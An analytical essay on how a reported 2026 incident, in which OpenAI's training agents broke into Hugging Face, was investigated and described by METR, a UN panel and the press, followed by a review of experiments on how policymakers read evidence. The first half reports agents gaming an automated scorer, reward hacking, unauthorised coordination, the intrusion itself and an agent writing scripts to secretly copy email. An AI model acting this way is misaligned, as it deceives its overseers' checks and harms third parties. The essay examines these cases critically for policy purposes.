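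A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and METR and Redwood depend on the company for access to future incidents. The objection does apply to the choice of dates, which the researchers could not change, but it goes too far as a judgement on the content, which includes a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI. In its summary, the UN panel calls the work "an independent investigation by METR" and mentions none of these conditions.

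The panel's sources overlap because OpenAI and METR interpreted many of the same records, which OpenAI held. Agreement between the two is good evidence that neither misread the records, but it can't reveal what is missing from them.

### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators infer an agent's motive, the goal that best explains its actions, from what it did and the reasoning it wrote while working. In July, OpenAI reported that the agents had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

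The August reports complicate this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours the agents could cheat on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to get the cheating past an automated scorer. OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the right answers. They had read that the public version of the test also checks how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Much of the intrusion therefore did not raise their scores.

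The simpler account, that the agents were stealing answers, continued to appear after these reports. In September, Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* still described the agents as looking for answers to their test.

In its brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel writes that the agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues instead that the agents had no goals of their own and served an assigned goal too well. Both readings fit the same behaviour because "assigned goal" can mean what OpenAI wanted, which was for the agents to solve the exercises honestly, or what its scorer rewarded, which was a correct answer however they got it. The panel's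 reading directs attention to training, and Social Europe's to the people who set the goals, but a regulator could investigate both.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should describe concealment more carefully. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that current training can lead agents to "conceal their actions", which most readers will take to mean hiding from people. The agents in the METR report mainly tried to deceive a scoring program that did not exist, and one section of that report is headed "Agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". This is still worrying, because a method that fools a program may also fool a person, but an official should know whether the investigators saw agents trying to deceive a program or people.

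The exercises themselves also played a part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort on a task. If the agents had been given solvable tasks, or been allowed to report that a task was impossible, they might have behaved differently.

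### From one incident to the way agents are trained

Most importantly, the panel connects this incident to AI training in general. In the press release, co-chair Bengio says, "Since this is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, this raises serious questions" about how AI agents are currently trained. "Misaligned" goals here are those that conflict with what the user or developer intends.

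The large number of agents adds less support than one might expect. Agents read each other's messages and copied each other's methods, so their behaviour was not independent. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 10. As with AISI's 19 actions, this is closer to one episode than to hundreds.

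OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that probing the test environment for ways to cheat and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this cheating, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. The rise within one run is better evidence about training than the intrusion alone, because the model and the monitoring method stay the same while the amount of training changes. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, reward cheating in only one of them, and give both the same exercises.

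Most of this training took place before 7 July, outside the dates that METR and Redwood mainly examined. The panel's gravest concern about this incident therefore rests largely on events that only OpenAI has investigated. The panel also draws on wider research into misaligned agents to support its general claim.

The statement that this was not an isolated observation is correct. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AISI's August report described similar behaviour by models from two companies. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’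 about humans losing control*.

But these cases show only that the behaviour recurs, not how often. Sixty incidents would be a rate of 0.6% in ten thousand runs, but 0.0006% in ten million. "Not isolated" also describes agents that cheat much better than agents that break into a company. In late July OpenAI wrote that its review had so far found no other activity of comparable severity or scale.

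A later case suggests that training may cause such behavior in more than one way. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that this came from training models to resist malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The case supports the panel's view that training deserves attention, but stopping training from rewarding cheating would not necessarily have prevented the agent from writing the scripts.

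A minister could have been told: "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, and OpenAI thinks its training may have encouraged this. Agents from other developers have also cheated and escaped their limits, but nobody knows how often."

### How far the panel went, and how far others took it

The panel made weaker claims about the future than some of its phrases suggest. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, which it defines as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It also refused to treat uncertainty about either as reassuring.

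The most widely repeated phrase was that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident is mixed evidence for this. The panel writes that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, with failures in isolation, credentials, monitoring and response. An intrusion past neglected safeguards is not evidence that well-run ones would fail. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, and ordinary good practice might not have stopped them.

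News reports made several of the panel's statements firmer or broader:

| Panel | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The "traditional model of safeguarding" is unravelling | Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026): "current firewalls" are |
| AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance | Hindustan Times: it must no longer count merely as corporate governance |
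| A review of possible options, with no recommendations | Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures* |
| Misbehaviour from May to July, including the intrusion | Legit.ng: the breach itself lasted from May to July |

The journalists' use of "calls for" is partly understandable, because the press release quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". That sounds like a recommendation, even if the brief makes none.

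### The evidence dilemma as an argument

UNRIC's *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, presents the evidence dilemma as a problem for any government that wants to regulate AI. The argument has four premises: good evidence comes slowly, serious harm may come first, rules written early may be wrong, and wrong rules are hard to undo. If all four are true, a government takes a real risk whether it acts or waits.

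The Hugging Face case supports the first premise only in part. The public knew within three days of the intrusion that an AI agent could break into a company. A detailed account of why it happened took 44 days, and nobody can yet say how often it would happen. Evidence about causes and rates takes much longer to arrive than evidence that something is possible. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, as saying that evidence often comes too late because AI develops so fast. In this case, some of the delay came from how OpenAI handled its own observations rather than from the science. Its staff saw the first signs in May, and no outsider heard of them until the summer.

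On the second premise, harm did come first, but it was limited and produced a large amount of evidence. If AI disasters are usually preceded by smaller failures of the same kind, governments can wait for these and learn from them. The dilemma is most severe for harms that give no such warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, as quoted in Hindustan Times. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". If both are right, governments have little time to act on the warning. But Amodei's figure is a personal forecast, and the intrusion is not evidence for or against it.

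The third premise is well supported. Many early proposals for AI rules focused on testing before public release. Such a rule would not have covered the main model in this incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering it because it also requires companies to address internal use. The panel also says that governance now has to deal with agents and their surroundings as well as models.

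Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rule. A legislature can easily let a reporting duty expire after two years, but a company that a ban has closed is harder to revive. Inaction can be irreversible too, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Reversibility also affects how much evidence a government needs. Suppose that waiting would mean acting too late, that a rule brings a net benefit $B$ if the danger is real, and that it wastes $C$ if it isn't. With a probability $p$ that the danger is real, acting is worthwhile when

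$$pB>(1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If $B$ is $10 billion and $C$ is $1 billion, the probability has to exceed about 9%. If the government can limit the waste to $200 million by repealing the rule quickly, 2% is enough. Weak evidence may therefore justify a cheap, temporary rule even when it doesn't justify a permanent one.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and swine flu

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, would reject waiting for proof. They accept that policy should rest on evidence, but argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study harms that are easy to measure and resemble past ones.

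The precedents they cite, tobacco and fossil fuels, show that demanding evidence can serve an industry's interests. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The precedents give weaker support for acting on thin evidence, because the evidence on smoking was extensive. The US Surgeon General's committee had reviewed more than 7,000 articles by 1964. Both cases also look clear in hindsight because the danger turned out to be real.

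The opposing view also has precedents. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing disorder, with roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In their 1978 study, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more at once than they had to, since they could have produced the vaccine first and decided later whether to use it. They also faulted officials for not working out in advance what evidence would change their minds.

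Casper and colleagues' main proposal, that the first AI regulations should produce evidence, avoids much of this danger. They list 15 goals, including model registers, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Such rules require developers to record and disclose information without restricting what they may build. The information is useful even if the feared danger proves small. After the July intrusion, METR similarly asked for systematic incident logs and investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers.

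Reporting rules also have drawbacks. They take up staff time, which small developers have the least of to spare, and a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. Publishing every incident could also lead to the overreaction that critics fear, if readers count incidents without knowing how many runs went well. Requiring developers to report the number of runs along with the number of incidents would help.

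### What medicine does when there is no time

In a health emergency, reviewers also have to report before the evidence is complete, and they can do so with a rapid review, which is a systematic review with some steps shortened. Under Cochrane's guidance, reviewers may search fewer databases and restrict the dates or languages. Two people screen a sample of the abstracts together, then one person screens the rest and a second checks the exclusions. One person extracts the data and another verifies it. Reviewers still set the question and the inclusion rules in advance, assess each study for bias and grade the certainty of the findings.

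Cochrane's rapid review of quarantine against COVID-19 came out on 8 April 2020, 27 days after its last literature search. It covered 29 studies, found that quarantine consistently appeared to help, and graded the evidence as low or very low in certainty. An update that September covered 51 studies. The World Health Organization published a "living" guideline on COVID-19 drugs, which it revised as trial results came in. In November 2020 it advised against remdesivir for hospital patients, and in April 2022 it recommended the drug for patients with milder illness who were at high risk. Each version was dated and included the strength of the recommendation.

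The UN panel worked almost as fast as the quarantine review, publishing its brief 26 days after the August reports. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates and keep earlier versions available. These are good rapid-review practices. But the panel's summary lists only the kinds of sources used and gives no search method or grades of certainty.

Certainty grades would have been especially useful because the brief's claims differ so much in strength. The claim that agents can leave a test environment and break into a company deserves high certainty. The claim that OpenAI's training contributed deserves less, since outsiders have hardly examined it. It is largely unknown how likely other companies' training methods are to lead to similar intrusions. An official reading the press release can't easily tell how certain each of these points is.

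The panel's biggest problem was a lack of evidence, which shortened methods would not have solved. A rapid review saves time when there are many studies to find and read, but the panel had few documents about this incident and no access to the records behind them. More time would have improved its wording, but only OpenAI could have given it better evidence about May and June.

### What officials did

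The panel published its brief as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, the same week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the Security Council. The findings should inform the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. The promised updates matter because the findings will be eight months old by then, and the agents they describe will probably be obsolete.

American officials moved faster, mostly by opening investigations. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general were looking into the incident, and Alabama, California, Florida and Montana had opened their own inquiries (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). The Senate inquiry, led by Josh Hawley, began before the panel published its brief, so the brief cannot have prompted it.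 Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation into a "massive artificial intelligence data breach". That wording goes beyond the published accounts, in which the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and no data from OpenAI's customers.

Nguyen and colleagues fear that talk of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents could hinder these inquiries. If investigators ask mainly why the model misbehaved, they may overlook the managers who designed its environment, and so help to build the company's defence. The August reports contain enough for investigators to avoid this by asking who approved tests with reduced safeguards, why the agents could reach shared infrastructure, and what happened to the observation in May. The panel's account also supports examining the managers' role, since they directly decide the environment in which an agent works. It holds that humans can lose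 control when an agent has a misaligned goal, can pursue it, and works in an environment that lets it do so.

The argument about responsibility soon reached the UN meeting, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that an AI company had warned of a 10% chance of extinction and also wanted the government to assume its liability. He answered, "We will not do that." Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, likewise called liability for one's own actions the first line of defence. Courts can apply existing liability law without settling how often agents misbehave, which makes it attractive when evidence is limited. But liability law compensates people only after they are harmed, and a court would still need the records that OpenAI holds.

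## What experiments show about how decision-makers read evidence

The inquiries that officials opened after the Hugging Face intrusion don't show which piece of evidence, if any, persuaded anyone, because the officials had read different accounts and already held different views. Researchers can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning officials to receive different versions of it. Any difference between the groups that is too large for chance can then be attributed to the message. Of the experiments described below, only one concerned AI policy, and it did not use test results. The others come from education, foreign aid and similar fields, so they are indirect evidence in GRADE's sense.

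### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They wrote six versions of the email. Two told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, two offered expert information with fact sheets, and two served as controls that only described the think tank. Each pair had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. All six invited the reader to a webinar that December.

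Schiff and Schiff counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

How much a 28% increase matters depends on the control group's engagement rate. If that rate were 10%, expert information would raise it to 12.8% and stories to 13.4%. With a third of the offices in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between stories and expert information would run from about −1.3 to +2.5 percentage points. So the experiment is good evidence that both kinds of email attract more attention than a bare introduction, but it can't show which of the two attracts more.

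Clicks also can't show what anyone believed. A click takes a second and may come from an aide, and nobody asked the legislators what they had learned or tracked how they voted. Yet Schiff and Schiff (2024) call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information in their essay for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, and write that stories appear to help legislators get up to speed. Both claims go beyond what clicks can show. The essay also gives the effect of stories as 30%, not 34%.

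Attention and agreement can move in opposite directions. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested messages to state legislators about public spending on childcare and found that stories could reduce legislators' support for it. Whether stories attract attention also depends on what they are compared with. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials about substance use, in which researchers wrote to legislators who already championed the issue. A Danish experiment compared four kinds of report with more than 6,000 political candidates. According to Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*, the candidates were more interested in statistics and public opinion than in news stories and rival parties.

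Other researchers have measured beliefs and positions directly. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost, and that expert research made those beliefs more accurate and tied them more closely to the legislators' positions on the proposals. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on randomly chosen bills and then comparing their positions. A similar study could show whether a briefing on an AI test changes legislators' support for a bill.

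The AI experiment is also old for this field. It took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had used a chatbot or taken a public position on one. Schiff and Schiff found the same response to ethical and economic emails in both parties. But in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) treat the apparent bipartisanship of early AI policymaking as something that can change, so the parties might differ if the experiment were repeated in 2026.

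### Good news and ignored intervals

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured people's beliefs before and after they saw new results. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, 40% were practitioners such as aid agency staff, and 39% were researchers. Senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

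Vivalt and Coville asked each person to assign probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. They then showed each person two hypothetical studies, one of which found an effect two percentage points better or worse than that person had expected. Some people saw narrow confidence intervals, some saw wide ones and some saw none. Afterwards, everyone stated their beliefs again.

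The standard of comparison was Bayes' rule, which gives a new result more weight when it is precise and when the reader was unsure beforehand:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k(\text{result} - \text{old estimate}), \qquad k=\frac{v^2}{v^2+s^2}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the reader's earlier belief and $s$ is the standard error of the result. Suppose an official expects the invented Model K to give novices an uplift of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 8. A trial then reports 15 points:

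| Trial | Standard error | Weight under Bayes' rule | New estimate | New estimate if the reader gives every trial 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 novices | 15 points | 22% | 7.2 points | 9 points |
| 200 novices | 7 points | 57% | 10.7 points | 9 points |

The reader in the last column gives too much weight to the small trial and too little to the large one. Vivalt and Coville found this tendency, which they call variance neglect, in all three groups. People also changed their estimates more after good news than after equally bad news. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, with 95% ranges that are 31% too narrow.

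Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew the programmes less well. The groups did not differ significantly in their biases, but with only about 84 policymakers in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

It is hard to say how the good-news bias would affect readers of AI risk estimates, because an experiment on aid programmes can't separate a preference for good news from a tendency to be impressed by large effects. The better result for an aid programme is also the larger number. When the estimate is of a dangerous capability, a larger number is bad news, so a reader who prefers welcome results would underrate a high uplift, while one who is impressed by large effects would overrate it.

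People paid more attention to precision when they saw a sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An official may therefore pay more attention to a result's precision when a briefing says "in a trial of 40 novices" than when it says "95% interval −15 to +45". But sample size can mislead when an outcome is rare, so a briefing on the largest laboratory trial should say that only nine of its 153 novices finished the core tasks.

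### Larger studies, more sites, closer to home

Education officials in the United States are legally required to use programmes backed by evidence. According to NCTQ's *What it takes for research to grab the attention of policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) surveyed more than 2,000 state and local officials for *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* to find out which evidence they prefer. Each official compared five pairs of studies on charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently). The studies varied at random in design, size (500 to 15,000 students), number of sites (1 to 25), and how closely the students and setting resembled the official's own district. Nakajima left out the findings so that officials couldn't choose a study because they agreed with its results.

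They preferred large studies, studies at several sites and studies in places like their own. They had no preference between experiments and observational studies, although experiments are much better at showing cause and effect. Similarly, an analysis from the Center for Global Development reports that telling officials elsewhere that a study was a randomised trial did not change how they updated their beliefs.

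These preferences partly favour a pooled estimate over a single study, since it draws on more participants and sites. But they would also favour a large, weak body of evidence over a small, strong trial. An official who goes by size might trust the Evaluation Cards database, which holds about 102,000 AI test results, more than a laboratory trial with 153 people, even though only the trial measured whether beginners could do the work.

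Nakajima also asked officials to predict the effect of charter schools on maths scores in one city, then showed some of them researchers' estimates and others the predictions of fellow officials. Officials revised their predictions more towards the researchers' estimates than towards those of other officials. Six weeks later, the average official gave the research nearly 20% of the weight and their own earlier view the rest. A weight that low can be reasonable, since Bayes' rule gave the trial with 40 novices only 22%. The research had a large and lasting effect only on officials who had also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers produced the estimate.

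Earlier research bears on whether to present one study or several. Nakajima cites research in which practitioners updated their beliefs more after trials at several sites than after a trial at one. Vivalt and Coville cite research in which showing people a meta-analysis instead of individual results had some success in improving how they updated. Both citations may refer to the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

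Variance neglect is another reason to pool the trials before writing the briefing. A reader who sees both trials of Model K and ignores their precision would take the simple average, 9.5 points, instead of the pooled estimate of about 6. But an official who receives only the pooled estimate won't learn whether the trials tested the same thing. A briefing could say: "Two trials with a total of 240 novices suggest an uplift of about 6 points. Both tested the same laboratory procedure, and the result could still be due to chance."

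### Helping officials respond to the size of an effect

Officials may respond too little to the size of an estimate even when they trust it. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) worked with the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences to survey 192 federal employees from 22 agencies. Each employee read descriptions of six invented programmes, which varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one. They then gave the highest cost at which they would support each programme.

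Toma and Bell found that the elasticity of officials' valuations with respect to a programme's impact was 0.33. An elasticity of 1 would mean that officials value a programme with twice the impact twice as much. At 0.33, doubling the impact raised the value by only about 26% ($2^{0.33}\approx1.26$), and a tenfold impact roughly doubled it. In a comparable sample of 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21.

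Two simple aids made officials more sensitive to a programme's impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the officials' elasticity by 0.26, so that they valued a programme with ten times the impact almost four times as much. A calculator that converted total cost into yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. Some of the low sensitivity may reflect what officials want, since launching a programme of any size can help an official's career. But the calculator gave them no new information, so some of it must also come from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

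If officials read risk estimates in the same way, they may barely distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. Converting the difference into at least 1,200 expected deaths a year serves the same purpose as Toma and Bell's calculator. The comparison isn't exact, because the calculator only rearranged facts that the officials already had, while an expected death toll from AI depends on guesses. Officials who find the converted figure easier to use may forget that it depends on guesses.

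Side-by-side presentation draws attention to all differences, even trivial ones. Evaluators who put two models in adjacent columns should note beside them which differences are too small to matter, such as 83 versus 87 correct answers out of 100.

### Ranges and trust

Evaluators sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on topics such as unemployment and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly after the verbal warnings.

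This finding favours "between 1 and 12 hours" over "about 5 hours, though this is uncertain", much as readers understand a probability word better when its range is printed beside it. But the participants were members of the public, and most of the figures were official statistics on familiar subjects. A minister who receives a range from 7% to 65% for a new hacking ability might react differently, because a range that wide seems to offer no guidance.

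Together, the experiments by van der Bles and by Vivalt and Coville suggest that giving a range does little harm to an evaluator's credibility but may do little to change the reader's estimate. An evaluator can help by stating what the range implies, such as "The trial is too small to tell us whether the model helps at all."

### Demonstrations and campaigners' accounts

Some decision-makers watch a demonstration instead of seeing an estimate. In April 2026, House members saw chatbots without safeguards in a closed-door session that alarmed at least two members of Congress. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes an earlier example in Sacramento, where the non-profit CivAI showed legislative staff simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and false news articles. CivAI had made them using publicly available AI tools and personal details from the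 web, such as LinkedIn profiles.

Like GAO's four tests, a demonstration can establish that something is possible. It takes a few minutes and works for people who would never read a technical report. But the audience doesn't see the presenter's failed attempts or what a criminal could do without AI.

Two members' alarm is also weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations. Reporters tend to quote people with strong reactions. Nobody recorded what the members thought beforehand, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a one-page summary instead. The presenters also have their own views. Lucas Hansen, one of CivAI's founders, told Pluribus News, "We're quite concerned about negative outcomes."

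Campaigners' accounts of private briefings have the same limits. In 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns to restrict the most powerful AI, published what it had learned from briefing more than 70 UK lawmakers and reported that few of them knew much about the risks. Other briefers can use this first-hand account to anticipate questions, but it doesn't measure the effect of the briefings. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who decline, and ControlAI had no comparison group, so lawmakers who later signed its statement might have signed it anyway.

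### The missing experiment

Of the experiments in this section, only Schiff and Schiff's, which tested emails about AI policy, concerned AI. None of the experiments showed officials a benchmark score, an uplift trial or a capability threshold. The advice in this section for AI evaluators therefore assumes that officials read a report on a dangerous model much as they read one on schools or cash transfers. They might not, because few officials have any experience to judge an AI test against, and the harm in question may never have happened.

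Researchers could adapt the design of *What policymakers want* (2026), from the People Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School. Policymakers see tables describing two programmes, with variations in the cost, the sample size and the kind of study behind each, from a focus group to a randomised experiment. They then say which programme, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use, which is much closer to a decision than a click is.

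Researchers could test how officials read evidence about AI by briefing them on a model they are told is fictional. One group would read about the trial with 40 novices, a second would read about both trials separately, and a third would get the pooled estimate. All would state the uplift they expect before and after reading, then choose between doing nothing, paying for more tests and requiring safeguards. Researchers would survey them again six weeks later to see whether any effects had lasted. A fourth group could watch a demonstration based on the same facts.

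The experiment would need four groups of about 170 people, or 680 officials in total, about eight times as many policymakers as Vivalt and Coville had. Groups of that size would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 55% of those who saw only the first trial chose to require safeguards, against 40% of those who saw the pooled estimate. Most of the officials could be legislative aides and civil servants, who are the right people to study anyway because they write the briefings. Researchers could ask them to summarise the evidence in one sentence, show those sentences to legislators, and measure how far the legislators' estimates are from the original result.
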